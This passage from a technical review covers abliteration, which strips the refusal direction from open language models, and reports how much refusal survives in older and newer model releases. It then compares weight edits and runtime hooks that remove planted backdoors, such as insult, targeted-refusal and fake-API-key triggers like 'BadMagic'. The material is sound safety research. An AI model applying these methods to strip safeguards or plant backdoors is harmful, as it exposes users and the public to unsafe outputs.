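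A model can also stop refusing without giving harmful answers. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the edited Gemma 7B wrote one that used harmless household ingredients. This response counts as a success for the edit if success means the absence of refusal phrases, but not if it is judged by a classifier for harmful content.

The edit did little damage to other abilities. Arditi and colleagues report results for the largest model of each of the five families on general knowledge (MMLU), science questions (ARC) and school mathematics (GSM8K), and every score changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. The edit therefore did some damage near the behavior it targeted, which general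 ability tests would miss.

### Older and newer releases

Philipp Weidmann, who develops the abliteration tool Heretic, has since reported that removing a direction works poorly on the latest models. Young tested this claim on five pairs of models. Each pair has an older and a newer release from the same family, 9 to 23 months apart. Four pairs are models with 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth is two small Qwen models.

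Young edited every model with three direction-based methods. One used a plain difference in means, one also preserved the size of each row of the weight matrix, and one removed four directions instead of one. A fourth method, arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), fits a larger change to each matrix without estimating a direction, so that the matrix's outputs on harmful prompts resemble its outputs on harmless ones. For each model and method, an automated search of fixed length picked, from the edits with a KL divergence of at most 0.1 at the first answer token, the one that left the fewest refusals on 100 development prompts.

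Each chosen model then responded to 972 other harmful prompts, and WildGuard, an automatic judge, classified each response as a refusal or not. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused, with the older model first and the newer one second.

| Pair | Unedited | Difference in means | Row sizes preserved | Four directions | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3.8 27B | 76.8, 89.9 | 47.4, 74.3 | 3.9, 14.0 | 42.7, 38.0 | 6.1, 40.4 |
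| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 88.3, 89.3 | 73.8, 90.1 | 45.2, 40.4 | 65.2, 67.8 | 26.6, 0.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | 83.2, 84.1 | 33.5, 68.3 | 3.6, 65.0 | 27.3, 41.7 | 13.3, 10.8 |
| Mistral Small 2409, 3.2 | 55.7, 73.6 | 32.8, 28.5 | 6.9, 4.0 | 3.7, 7.2 | 4.9, 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B | 72.1, 88.5 | 20.6, 54.6 | 13.8, 18.0 | 12.2, 21.9 | 4.7, 18.9 |

Only 8 of the 40 edited models in the table refused fewer than 5 percent of the prompts. The plain difference in means, the method closest to the original procedure, never brought refusal below 20 percent. On Gemma 4, the search with this method found no edit that brought refusals on the development prompts below 98 percent until the KL divergence reached 3, thirty times the limit.

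Young's results supported Weidmann's claim less clearly. Averaged across the direction-based methods, the newer model kept more refusal than the older one by 36.9 points in the OLMo pair, 17.3 in the small Qwen pair, 10.7 in the larger Qwen pair and 4.7 in the Gemma pair. In the Mistral pair it kept 1.2 points less. The average for the small Qwen pair includes a fifth method that Young tried only on that pair. With ARA, the newer model kept anywhere from 26.0 points less refusal, in the Gemma pair, to 34.4 points more, in a Qwen pair.

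Several of these gaps have other explanations. The newer Qwen and Mistral models refused 13 to 18 points more than their predecessors before any edit, which accounts for most or all of the gap in both Qwen pairs. The Gemma gap came entirely from Young's set of 200 prompts about malicious code. On the four public prompt sets, the newer Gemma kept 6.8 points less refusal than the older one.

The search also gives different results each time. Young repeated all ten edits of the small pair with a different random seed, and the share of refusals changed significantly in every case, by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. With the new seed, ARA's 14.2-point gap between the two small models disappeared. Young edited each larger model only once per method, and had to assume that their results vary about as much as those of the small ones. On that assumption, only the OLMo pair shows a direction-based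 increase that clearly exceeds the noise under both statistical models Young tried. A defender should therefore test the exact edited weights they will deploy, because a second run of the same procedure may produce a noticeably worse model.

Edits can also lower refusal rates below these figures. Young tested eight edited models published by others, and four of them refused less than Young's own best edit of the same original. The published edit of Qwen3.8 27B refused 1.4 percent of the prompts, compared with 14.0 percent for Young's, and the published edit of Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7 percent, compared with 10.8 percent. The outputs of these published models on harmless prompts differed more from the originals' than those of Young's edits did, but their average benchmark scores were within a point of the originals'. The newer models' apparent resistance to editing was partly due to Young's short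 search and limit on KL divergence.

All these percentages come from WildGuard's labels, which no person checked. A simple search for refusal phrases in the first 100 tokens gave the same average over all edited models, but on a typical model it differed from WildGuard by 7.0 points, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. With a second automatic judge, the OLMo increase was 32.3 points instead of 36.9, so the main finding holds under both judges.

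### Correcting the edit for post-norm models

Four of the eight larger models (both Gemmas and both OLMos) are post-norm, and Young's main edits did not account for the leak through the normalization step. The edits were also incomplete in other ways the proof does not cover, because they changed the attention and MLP output matrices at strengths set by the search, and the difference-in-means edit left the embedding matrix unchanged.

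Young corrected the row-preserving method for the gains and reran it on the four models to see how much the normalization mattered. Refusal fell from 45.2 to about 41 percent in Gemma 2, from 40.4 to about 20 percent in Gemma 4, from 3.6 to about 0.5 percent in OLMo 2, and from 65.0 to about 57.5 percent in Olmo 3.1.

The leak is probably real, though its effect varies between models with the same kind of architecture. Refusal fell in all four models with the corrected edits, as the algebra predicts. Some of each drop could be chance, because the corrected edits came from separate searches. Two runs of the search on the small models typically differ by about 13 points, and only the drop in Gemma 4 is larger than that. Young confirmed that the edited weights had the intended property but did not measure how much of the direction remained in the residual stream of the running models. A defender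 can measure this with a few prompts to check directly whether the edit worked.

The leak does not explain why Olmo 3.1 is so much harder to edit than OLMo 2, since the newer model still refused 57 points more after the correction. Young points to an experiment on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, in which training on more varied refusal openings spread refusal over more dimensions and weakened single-vector ablation. Another possible explanation is self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a component that an edit has removed. ARA cut refusal in Olmo 3.1 to 10.8 percent by changing the same kinds of matrices, which fits the idea that one estimated direction missed much of the behavior. Young cautions that this comparison is not conclusive, because ARA differs from the other methods in several ways.

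The correction substantially lowered benchmark scores in two of the four models. Gemma 4 lost an average of 21.4 points across five benchmarks, with a 53.0-point drop on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. OLMo 2 lost 8.1 points on average, while its refusal rate fell 3.1 points. Both edits met the limit on KL divergence, but Young measured it only at the first token of the answer, and a model can begin its answers normally and still write broken code.

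Across 56 edited models, the KL divergence at the first token did not correlate with the change in benchmark scores (−0.03). The divergence over whole answers did (−0.48), and models with larger divergences tended to lose more. This favors measuring damage over whole responses, as Kim and colleagues do, rather than at the last token of the prompt, as Arditi and colleagues do.

### The cost to other abilities

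Apart from the corrected versions, Young's edits had fairly little effect on benchmark scores, with average changes between −4.2 and +0.9 points. An earlier paper by Young, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (December 2025), found more variation. It compared four tools on 16 models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, but only three of the models had benchmark scores from both before and after editing.

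The largest changes were on GSM8K, where they ranged from +1.51 to −18.81 points. Both extremes came from Yi-1.5 9B, which scored 70.89 percent before editing, 72.40 percent after one tool and 52.08 percent after Heretic. The standard error of these scores is about 1.3 points, so the gain could easily be chance, but the loss is far too large for that. With Heretic, DeepSeek 7B lost 4.47 points and Mistral 7B only 0.15, so Heretic's average loss of 7.81 points on this test comes mostly from its edit of Yi.

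The two gentler tools changed the GSM8K average by less than 0.3 points, but this is hard to interpret because the paper reports remaining refusals only for Heretic. A tool that barely changes a model will preserve its mathematical ability but may also leave most of its refusals in place. After editing with Heretic, eight models still refused between 2 and 54 of 100 harmful prompts. The models that kept more refusals also tended to have predictions that had moved further from the original (a correlation of 0.87). This suggests that some models don't suit this kind of edit, since a trade-off between removing refusals and preserving the model would produce the opposite pattern. Each result again comes from a single run.

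Benchmarks measure whether a model answers correctly, so they can miss a change in its inclinations. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), a preregistered study still in draft, looked for such a change with a task in which skill hardly matters. A model acting as a fund's research director read a fixed set of analysts' notes and bet on whether a stock would rise or fall over the coming week. The study tested Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 30B and an abliterated version of each on 60 Warsaw Stock Exchange companies over 18 weeks, with five answers per case, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The original models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

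The abliterated models were more optimistic than the originals, betting on a rise 12.2 points more often in the Gemma pair (95 percent interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 points more often in the Qwen pair (5.0 to 9.7). Share prices mostly rose during the period, but both models in each pair were given the same notes, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. No model did better than holding the shares. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. The edited models also gave longer justifications for their decisions.

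Of Fafuła's three preregistered predictions, only the one about optimism held up. The second concerned statements of very low confidence, which almost never occurred in any of the models. The third concerned words that express doubt, but Fafuła did not fix the word list before the experiment, so that result is exploratory. All the abliterated models came from one publisher, whose procedure is not fully public. The study therefore shows a side effect of abliterated models as people download them, but cannot isolate how much of it comes from the projection.

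Fafuła also had to discard one complete run because the edited Gemma came with an outdated chat template (the file that formats the conversation for the model) that garbled the system prompt. Anyone comparing an edited model with its original should check that both receive exactly the same text.

### From refusal to backdoors

The leak in post-norm models also affects edits against backdoors, which need to be more complete than edits against refusal. If an uncensored model still refuses 4 percent of requests, that is a minor problem because the user can rephrase them. But an attacker who knows a backdoor's trigger can keep trying it. If the backdoor still fired in 4 percent of attempts, independently each time, 50 attempts would have an 87 percent chance of setting it off at least once.

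Testing a backdoor edit is also harder, because a defender can test only the triggers she knows, whereas Young could measure refusal with almost any harmful request. The edited Llama 2 models behaved very differently with and without a system prompt, so she should also measure the attack success rate with the system prompt the model will be deployed with, and with others.

The size of the side effects from removing refusal is a poor guide to the size of those from removing a backdoor. Refusal draws on a model's general representation of harm, and its direction probably overlaps with much else that the model does. A backdoor that prints a fixed insult may have little in common with ordinary abilities, so removing it may have fewer side effects. The side effects may be larger for a backdoor whose output is itself a refusal, since removing its direction can weaken the refusals that the model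 ought to keep.

It is also unclear whether a backdoor is easier to capture in one direction than refusal is. Developers train refusal across many topics and phrasings, while a few hundred poisoned examples teach one response to one cue, which may well be simpler for the model to represent. But Young cites work in which developers trained Llama 3 8B to keep refusing while its refusal direction was ablated, which cut the ablation attack's success rate from 53 to 10 percent. An attacker could presumably train a backdoor to survive ablation in the same way.

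## Experiments that removed or suppressed planted backdoors

Planted backdoors allow a direct test of removal because researchers can count how often the backdoor still fires after an intervention. In October 2026, Kim and colleagues published the most thorough test of a permanent edit. Their method, NEEDLE, is weight orthogonalization with the added constraint that the edit should not change the model's refusals of harmful requests. Other groups have suppressed planted backdoors with hooks, in other models and with other measures of success.

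### How NEEDLE edits the weights

At each layer, NEEDLE uses a backdoor direction b and a refusal subspace. The backdoor direction comes from the comparison of triggered and untriggered responses described earlier. The refusal subspace is spanned by four perpendicular directions that together account for much of the model's refusal behavior. Kim and colleagues collect the backdoored model's responses to harmful prompts and use the automatic judge WildGuard to label each one as a refusal or an answer. They then pair 100 refusals with 100 answers to other prompts about the same kind of harm. The difference between the two groups' average activations gives the main refusal direction. The other three are the directions along which the differences within individual pairs vary most around that average difference.

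The team used hooks to check that these four directions affect refusal. At a middle layer of Gemma 3 4B, ablating the main refusal direction cut refusals from 95.3 to 48.4 percent on 128 harmful prompts, and ablating all four cut them to 18.0 percent. Removing equally large amounts along random directions also lowered refusals, to between 56 and 81 percent, so part of the drop comes from simply disturbing the model. In Qwen3 4B, the refusal rate was 43.8 percent after ablating all four directions and 73 to 81 percent after the random removals.

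Write R for the matrix whose columns are the four refusal directions. The part of b that lies outside the refusal subspace is

u = b − R(Rᵀb)

and the edit replaces each output matrix W by

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

Plain orthogonalization subtracts b(bᵀW) instead. Both edits cancel the output's component along b, but NEEDLE does so by moving the output along u, which is perpendicular to every refusal direction. Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², NEEDLE's edited matrix W′ satisfies bᵀW′ = 0 and cannot write along the backdoor direction. Since Rᵀu = 0, RᵀW′ = RᵀW, so the matrix's output along the refusal directions is unchanged.

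In a two-dimensional example, b = (0.8, 0.6), the only refusal direction is (0, 1), and the output is (5, 5). The output's component along b is 4 + 3 = 7. Plain orthogonalization subtracts 7b and leaves (−0.6, 0.8), so the refusal component falls from 5 to 0.8. NEEDLE uses u = (0.8, 0), with ‖u‖² = 0.64. It subtracts 7u/0.64 = (8.75, 0) and leaves (−3.75, 5), which has no component along b and keeps the full 5 along the refusal direction, but it moves the output 8.75 units instead of 7. The ratio of these distances is 1/‖u‖, which grows without limit as b approaches the refusal subspace.

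Editing one layer changes the inputs to later layers, so their refusal components drift even though their own matrices preserve those components. Kim and colleagues therefore edit layers 12 to 34 in order. After orthogonalizing a layer's attention and MLP output matrices, they run the partly edited model and measure d, the difference between the refusal components of the original and edited residual streams. They then add a correction to the MLP output matrix that should reproduce d from the MLP's internal activations t.

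This is a linear regression from thousands of numbers to four, fitted on four token positions in each of about 300 responses. With more unknowns than observations, ordinary least squares has no unique answer, so they use ridge regression, which also penalizes large coefficients:

minimize Σ ‖Ct − d‖² + λ‖C‖²

The correction to the matrix is VC, where V = R − u(bᵀR)/‖u‖². The columns of V have no component along b, so the correction cannot bring the backdoor direction back.

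Gemma 3 normalizes the MLP output before adding it to the residual stream. The team adjusts the regression for this with a first-order approximation but describes no such adjustment for the removal step, so some of the backdoor direction presumably leaks through the normalization, as it did in Young's edits. Any such leak did not prevent good results on Gemma. The edit also differs from a residual-stream hook with the same directions, because each layer has its own b and because the edit leaves in the stream whatever the first 11 layers wrote along b.

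### Twelve backdoored models

Kim and colleagues trained backdoors into Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B with three target behaviors:

- an insult in reply to any request ("sentiment steering");
- a fixed sentence declining a harmless request ("targeted refusal");
- a line with a fake secret API key in any code the model writes ("code injection").

Each behavior came with two triggers, the word BadMagic and a statement of the current year at the start of the prompt, making six backdoors per model. The experiments tested each backdoor with 200 triggered prompts before and after the edit, and compared NEEDLE with four defenses that fine-tune the model further. SFT trains on 100 ordinary instructions with good answers. OSFT uses the same examples but inserts the trigger into each prompt, so the model learns to answer normally despite it. CROW penalizes abrupt changes between neighboring layers. BD-VAX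 trains several clean and backdoored copies, compares their weights to find suspicious components, and then fine-tunes.

| Defence | Gemma: mean ASR | Gemma: KL | Qwen: mean ASR | Qwen: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.50% | – | 99.08% | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.67% | 0.03 | 5.00% | 0.11 |
| SFT | 69.25% | 0.54 | 65.42% | 0.57 |
| OSFT | 29.42% | 0.50 | 29.58% | 0.55 |
| CROW | 5.00% | 0.64 | 63.25% | 0.38 |
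| BD-VAX | 37.58% | 0.73 | 27.75% | 0.69 |

NEEDLE had the lowest average ASR on both models and changed predictions on untriggered prompts far less than any fine-tuning did, as measured by KL divergence from the backdoored model. It lowered scores on five general benchmarks by 0.48 percent on Gemma and 0.72 percent on Qwen, relative to the backdoored model. CROW had nearly as low an ASR on Gemma but lowered Gemma's benchmark performance by 14.80 percent and made harmful answers 19.8 percentage points more common. The other three defences slightly raised the benchmark scores on both models, so their larger KL divergence partly reflects improvement.

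The overall averages obscure differences between backdoors. OSFT is the fairest comparison for NEEDLE because it also requires the trigger. On the four insult and refusal backdoors, OSFT left an average ASR of 0.25 percent on Gemma and 0.5 percent on Qwen, compared with 2.5 and 7.5 percent for NEEDLE. OSFT did badly only on code injection, where ASR stayed between 84 and 91.5 percent, while NEEDLE reduced it to 0 on all four models. But Kim and colleagues trained OSFT on the same general instructions for every attack, whereas they estimated NEEDLE's direction for code injection from coding prompts. The code backdoor fires only when the user asks for code, so OSFT's examples probably seldom activated it, leaving little for the training to correct. OSFT might have done much better with coding examples.

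The stronger argument for NEEDLE is its smaller side effects. On the insult and refusal backdoors, KL divergence was 0.31 to 0.81 for OSFT and 0.01 to 0.22 for NEEDLE. On the refusal backdoors, the model also answered more harmful prompts after either method, with an increase of 12 to 19 percentage points for OSFT and 2 to 9 for NEEDLE.

A result of 0 successes in 200 prompts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5 percent, which would matter against an attacker who can retry.

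### The overlap with refusal

The same experiments included plain weight orthogonalization, without the refusal constraint. On Gemma's insult backdoor with the BadMagic trigger, it cut ASR from 100 to 5.5 percent, and NEEDLE cut it to 3.0 percent. The difference, 11 responses against 6, could easily be chance. The two edits differed much more on safety. The share of the 749 harmful test prompts that the model answered harmfully rose by 14.0 points after the plain edit and by 5.8 points after NEEDLE. The pattern was the same on Qwen, where the plain edit left ASR at 2.5 percent and raised the share of harmful answers by 12.8 points, compared with 2.0 percent and 4.0 points for NEEDLE.

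Kim and colleagues found that even a backdoor that makes the model print an insult overlaps with refusal. They measured the overlap as the cosine similarity between the backdoor direction and the refusal directions, averaged over the edited layers. A value of 0 means the backdoor direction is perpendicular to the refusal subspace, and a value of 1 means the direction lies entirely within that subspace.

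| Backdoor | Gemma: main refusal direction | Gemma: all four | Qwen: main refusal direction | Qwen: all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Code injection | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Targeted refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

Both models have 2,560 dimensions, so a random direction would have a similarity of only about 0.04 with a four-dimensional subspace. The code backdoor is well above that, and the insult backdoor is far above it. Most of the insult's overlap lies outside the main refusal direction, which explains why protecting that one direction helped little. It left an increase of 11.6 points in harmful answers on Gemma. (Another passage of the paper gives 0.73 instead of 0.86 for Qwen's targeted refusal, so that figure is uncertain.)

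The sequential correction seems to matter less than the choice of subspace. With four protected directions, harmful answers rose by 6.7 points without the regression correction and by 5.8 points with it, a difference too small to mean much on 749 prompts. The regression method also hardly mattered, since replacing ridge regression with either of two alternatives changed ASR by at most 2.5 points.

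The safety damage did not show up in KL divergence on everyday prompts, which was 0.04 for the plain edit and 0.05 for NEEDLE. A defender who checked only ASR and KL divergence would have preferred the plain edit or rated the two equal.

One weakness of the safety figures is that the models answered harmful prompts at very different rates before any edit. The Gemma models with the insult backdoor, whose training data contained no refusals of harmful requests, answered 48 and 64 percent of them. The targeted-refusal models, whose data included such refusals, answered 4 to 7 percent. NEEDLE's average drop of 3.7 points in harmful answers on Qwen also comes from a single model, whose rate fell from 57.0 to 28.5 percent. Without that model, the average is an increase of 1.2 points.

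### What remained after the edit

Targeted refusal was the hardest backdoor for NEEDLE. Depending on the trigger, ASR was 0 or 6.5 percent on Gemma and 11.5 or 15.5 percent on Qwen. This backdoor is difficult because, in the two-dimensional example, the edit keeps the refusal component of 5 whether a genuine refusal or the backdoor put it there. Kim and colleagues partly get around this by including triggered prompts in the regression and using the refusal component of the same prompt without its trigger as the target. The trigger's signal along the backdoor direction was also weaker than for the insult backdoor, by two to four orders of magnitude in Gemma's edited layers.

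False alarms cannot explain these remaining cases, because the phrase list matched at most 1.5 percent of responses to untriggered prompts. An attacker could therefore improve a backdoor's chances of surviving this kind of edit by choosing an output that resembles one defenders want to protect.

Editing all 34 layers of Gemma instead of starting at layer 12 lowered the insult backdoor's ASR from 3 percent to 0 and shrank the increase in harmful answers to 2.1 points. This fits the algebra, since the early layers could no longer pass a component in the direction b through the skip connections. But the loss on general benchmarks rose from 0.21 to 4.05 percent, and the KL divergence from 0.05 to 0.22.

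The tokens used to estimate the direction mattered more than any of these choices. After plain orthogonalization on Gemma, ASR was still 100 percent when the direction was estimated from the last token of the prompt, the kind of position that Arditi and colleagues used for refusal. It was 78.5 percent with the first response token and 5.5 percent with all response tokens. The choice mattered less on Qwen, where the corresponding figures were 9.0, 26.5 and 2.5 percent. A defender who copies the procedure for refusal could wrongly conclude that a backdoor has no usable direction, when the direction was only estimated from the wrong tokens.

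Kim and colleagues translated the backdoor directions into vocabulary words to see what they had removed. The insult direction gave "stupid" and "idiot", the code direction gave "KEY" and "SECRET", and random directions gave unrelated words. Pieces of the trigger, such as "Bad" and "MAGIC", also appeared. This is good evidence that the directions belong to the planted behavior, though it also suggests that they mix the trigger with the response.

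The method also worked in three further models with the insult backdoor and the BadMagic trigger. ASR fell from 100 to 0.5 percent in Gemma 3 12B. It fell to 5.0 percent in Gemma 3 4B and 2.0 percent in Qwen3 4B when the attacker had trained all the weights instead of a small adapter. Harmful answers rose by at most 2.5 points, and the KL divergence was 0.01 in all three. These models were trained on 1,500 extra examples, including refusals of harmful requests, that the original insult models lacked, so the smaller side effects may come from that data rather than from model size or training method. The team has not tested targeted refusal, the hard case, at 12 billion parameters, or any backdoor designed to evade this kind of removal. It also has not tested whether the edit lasts through further fine-tuning.

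### Subtracting a vector at run time

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment with a runtime hook in *Backdoor Attribution* (listed in the ICML program as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*). They planted three backdoors in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 10 percent of them poisoned. One made the model label world news as sports, one made it refuse every request after "Current year: 2024", and one made it answer harmful requests containing the word SUDO.

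Researchers looked for the attention heads that carry the trigger's signal. They averaged each head's output at the last token of triggered prompts. Then, on clean prompts, they replaced one head's output at a time with its triggered average and measured how much more likely the attacker's output became. They called the heads with the largest effect "backdoor heads" and summed those heads' triggered averages to get a single backdoor vector v. To steer the model, they added a multiple of v to a single hidden state. According to *SafeSeek* (2026), a later paper on locating such components, a negative multiple suppresses the backdoor and a positive one activates it.

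Yu and colleagues report that subtracting the vector v brought ASR as low as 0.39 percent, or one response in 256, and that adding it to clean inputs raised ASR to nearly 100 percent. This shows that the vector controls the planted output. Unlike the backdoor directions above, however, v is an average over triggered prompts alone, with no average over untriggered prompts subtracted. It therefore includes whatever the chosen heads write on every prompt, and subtracting v removes that too.

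An independent researcher repeated the experiment on the refusal backdoor with the original code and the same two models, and got similar attack success rates (ASR). The vector reduced ASR by 95 percent on Llama 2 and 75 percent on Qwen2.5. For this backdoor, ASR counts only responses that contain the exact text "I am sorry. I can not help with that." The researcher read the responses and found that when the vector was applied at layer 20 of Llama 2, the layer with the lowest ASR, 69.5 percent of them were "Sorry. I can not help with that." These refusals were counted as successful suppression of the backdoor.

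To measure whether the model had become useful again, the researcher had Gemini 3 Flash sort each response into good, strange, wrong or refused, and defined a behavioral attack success rate (BASR):

BASR = 1 − (share of good answers after removal) / (share of good answers expected without the backdoor)

If a random half of the answers turn into refusals with new wording, ASR is 0 and BASR is 50 percent. If the model answers triggered prompts as well as it answers ordinary ones, both are 0.

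| Model | Good answers expected | Good answers with the vector | Reduction in ASR | Reduction in BASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65.6% | 30.5% | 95% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.8% | 20.7% | 75% | 28% |

These figures are for the best layer under the new measure. On Llama 2 that was layer 11, where the vector produced about ten times as many good answers as at layer 20 and fewer than half as many refusals. Choosing by ASR would have selected the wrong layer.

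BASR treats a wrong answer like a refusal, so the 46 percent combines what is left of the backdoor with the damage from the hook, and it is not the share of the backdoor that the hook removed. The result also rests on one backdoor, one person's set of categories and one automatic judge. The researcher checked 280 of the judge's labels by hand and agreed with 91 percent. After a second look at the disagreements, the errors were split about evenly between the judge and the researcher. The judge made too few errors to explain the fall from 95 to 46 percent.

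Silencing the backdoor heads worked even less well on this backdoor than subtracting their vector. Yu and colleagues say that ablating about 3 percent of all heads cuts ASR by about 90 percent, but for the refusal backdoor with 32 heads silenced, they reported an ASR of 69.5 percent on Llama 2 and 90.6 percent on Qwen2.5. In the reproduction on Llama 2, nearly all of the apparent improvement came from the model refusing in different words, and the real improvement was about 1 percent. As the researcher silenced more heads, both models also gave worse answers to ordinary prompts and began to refuse harmless requests. In Qwen2.5, this started with two heads, before the backdoor had weakened noticeably.

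These findings also bear on NEEDLE, although its keyword list would have caught "Sorry. I can not help with that", so rewording alone cannot explain its low ASR on targeted refusal. The insult and code backdoors leave more room for error, because a response without the insult or the key counts as a successful removal even if it is nonsense. Kim and colleagues rightly want the edited model to treat a triggered prompt as the backdoored model treats the same prompt without its trigger, but their KL figures do not test this directly. On triggered prompts, the figures compare the two models on the same text, where a successful removal should produce a large difference. A simple, direct test would compare the edited model's predictions with the trigger to the backdoored model's predictions without it. A plot of Gemma's activations shows triggered responses moving back among the untriggered ones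 after the edit, which is encouraging but indirect evidence.

### Hooks without a clean dataset

In *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026) propose CS-ADS, a method that uses no auxiliary model or extra dataset. It compares relatively benign settings with relatively poisoned ones. The idea is that two prompt pairs can carry the same benign meaning in different proportions even if the backdoor affects both to a similar degree.

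A simplified example shows why this could work. Suppose one activation is 3s + 5b and another is s + 5b, where s is the benign content and b is the backdoor. Their difference is 2s, which contains no backdoor. Removing the s component from either activation then leaves 5b, and the hook can steer away from b. Real activations will not separate so cleanly, and the method depends on finding settings that change the amount of benign content but not the backdoor's contribution.

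Zhong and colleagues report that CS-ADS defended well against several state-of-the-art attacks, in some cases better than steering vectors computed from a dataset. This is notable because all the other methods here that work well rely on a known trigger. Kim and colleagues object that hooks of this kind add computation during inference. The hook adds only one addition per steered position if the defender computes the vectors once, but at least one more pass through the model if each request needs its own comparison. Kim and colleagues also say that such methods rely on a clean reference model, but CS-ADS avoids one.

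### Directions that detect and directions that control

Locating the trigger's signal is easier than finding a place to interrupt it. Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of their backdoored models, which identified triggered prompts with 90 to 100 percent accuracy from the first layer on. However, the model may not use the signal in the same form that the classifiers detect.

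In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction on Gaperon, a family of English and French models with harmless backdoors planted in pretraining. The trigger, a fixed sequence of three Latin words, makes the model continue an English text in French or German. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions ("features") from a large learned dictionary. A hook then rebuilds the activation without the features that respond to the trigger. This resembles directional ablation, except that a feature contributes only when it is active.

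The results depended heavily on where in the model the features were removed. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing features from the residual stream after layer 15 lowered the share of triggered prompts that made the model switch to French by 79 percentage points when the autoencoder's training data included extra triggered examples, and by 38 points when it was trained on ordinary pretraining data. At layer 26, the drop was 6 points with either kind of data. Features from the attention and MLP outputs often identified the trigger almost perfectly, but removing them rarely stopped the switch.

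Weight edits act on those same attention and MLP outputs, so editing a single output matrix would probably fail here for the same reason as a hook at that point. NEEDLE and full orthogonalization avoid the problem by changing the matrices of many layers, so that none of those layers can rebuild the component.

Antoun and colleagues also build on earlier findings that the Gaperon triggers take over the model's normal language components instead of forming a separate circuit. In those experiments, disrupting the whole bottleneck that carries the trigger's signal weakened the backdoor but also harmed normal abilities. The overlap between insults and refusal in NEEDLE's models may be another case of a backdoor reusing normal components. If a backdoor connects a new trigger to existing components, a defender wants to remove the connection and leave the components intact, but a difference in means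 over responses captures some of both.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The hook's 0.39 percent and NEEDLE's average of 1.67 percent are not good evidence that the hook works better, because the experiments have little in common, as the table shows.

| | Kim and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Antoun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Weight edit | Hook (subtraction) | Hook (feature removal) |
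| Models | Gemma 3, Qwen3 | Llama 2, Qwen2.5 | Gaperon |
| Direction | Difference in means, one per layer | Sum of average head outputs | Learned features |
| Place | Output matrices of layers 12–34 | One hidden state | One layer |
| Success means | No listed phrase in the response | No exact target sentence (refusal backdoor) | No switch of language |

The 0.39 percent figure is the lowest value from a search over settings, while the 1.67 percent figure is an average over six backdoors with fixed settings. The experiments match most closely on the refusal backdoor with a 2024 trigger. NEEDLE left an ASR of 6.5 percent on Gemma 3 and 15.5 percent on Qwen3, and the reproduced hook left roughly 5 percent on Llama 2 and 25 percent on Qwen2.5. Even these results come from different models and scoring rules, and only the hook's answers have been checked for quality.

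The only work found that uses one backdoor direction for both runtime steering and weight orthogonalization is on images. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied image classifiers that split a picture into patches and process the patches as tokens. A trigger, such as a small pattern in the picture, makes the classifier choose the attacker's label. They computed the difference in means between clean and triggered images, then either subtracted this vector at one layer with a hook or orthogonalized the embedding and every attention and MLP output matrix against it.

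| 33 classifiers, average | Triggered images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.1% |
| Hook on the summary token only | 21.3% |
| Hook on all tokens | 53.8% |
| Weight orthogonalization | 64.7% |

The weight edit also cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 97.7 to 6.7 percent, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8 to 82.0 percent. It failed only once, on one of the three datasets, against an attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole image. The trigger distorts the image, which explains at least part of the gap between 64.7 and 82.0 percent.

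The permanent edit beats the hook on these figures, but the hook was at a disadvantage. Karayalçin and colleagues deliberately left its strength untuned and applied it at one layer, while the edit covered the whole network. The hook on all tokens also used a separate vector for each position in the image, whereas an edit to a shared matrix has to use one vector everywhere. They wanted to show that the direction causes the backdoor behavior, and the results of both interventions support that. Defenders can't use these results to judge how a hook and an edit compare under matched conditions.

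### The test that is missing

No published experiment on language models appears to have applied the same backdoor direction both as a runtime hook and as a weight edit under matched conditions. Kim and colleagues had the models, directions and working hooks for this comparison, but they used the hooks only to test the refusal directions.

Such a test needs one backdoored model, one direction per layer or one for the whole model, and a fixed set of layers. On these it would compare four interventions:

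- weight orthogonalization of the output matrices in the chosen layers;
- a hook on the outputs of the same matrices, which should match the edit up to rounding and so checks the code;
- directional ablation of the residual stream after every addition in the same layers;
- activation addition at one layer, with the layer and strength tuned on separate prompts.

Comparing the edit with residual-stream ablation would show whether the component that enters the first edited layer belongs to the backdoor or to the model's normal activity. Running the test on one model that normalizes sublayer outputs, such as Gemma 3, and one that does not, such as Qwen3, would show how much the leak through the normalization matters for backdoors.

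Each intervention should be tested on the same prompts with the same measures. These would include ASR with a generous phrase list, BASR, the share of harmful requests answered, and KL divergence over whole responses, both on untriggered prompts and between triggered prompts after the intervention and untriggered ones before it. The refusal backdoor should be included because it was the hardest for NEEDLE and because the reproduced hook failed on it in a way that ASR did not detect. With 200 prompts per condition, an ASR of 5 percent versus 1 percent is ten responses versus two, a difference barely larger than chance would produce. With 1,000 prompts, it would be 50 versus 10, which a defender could rely on.

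## Fine-tuning an edited model

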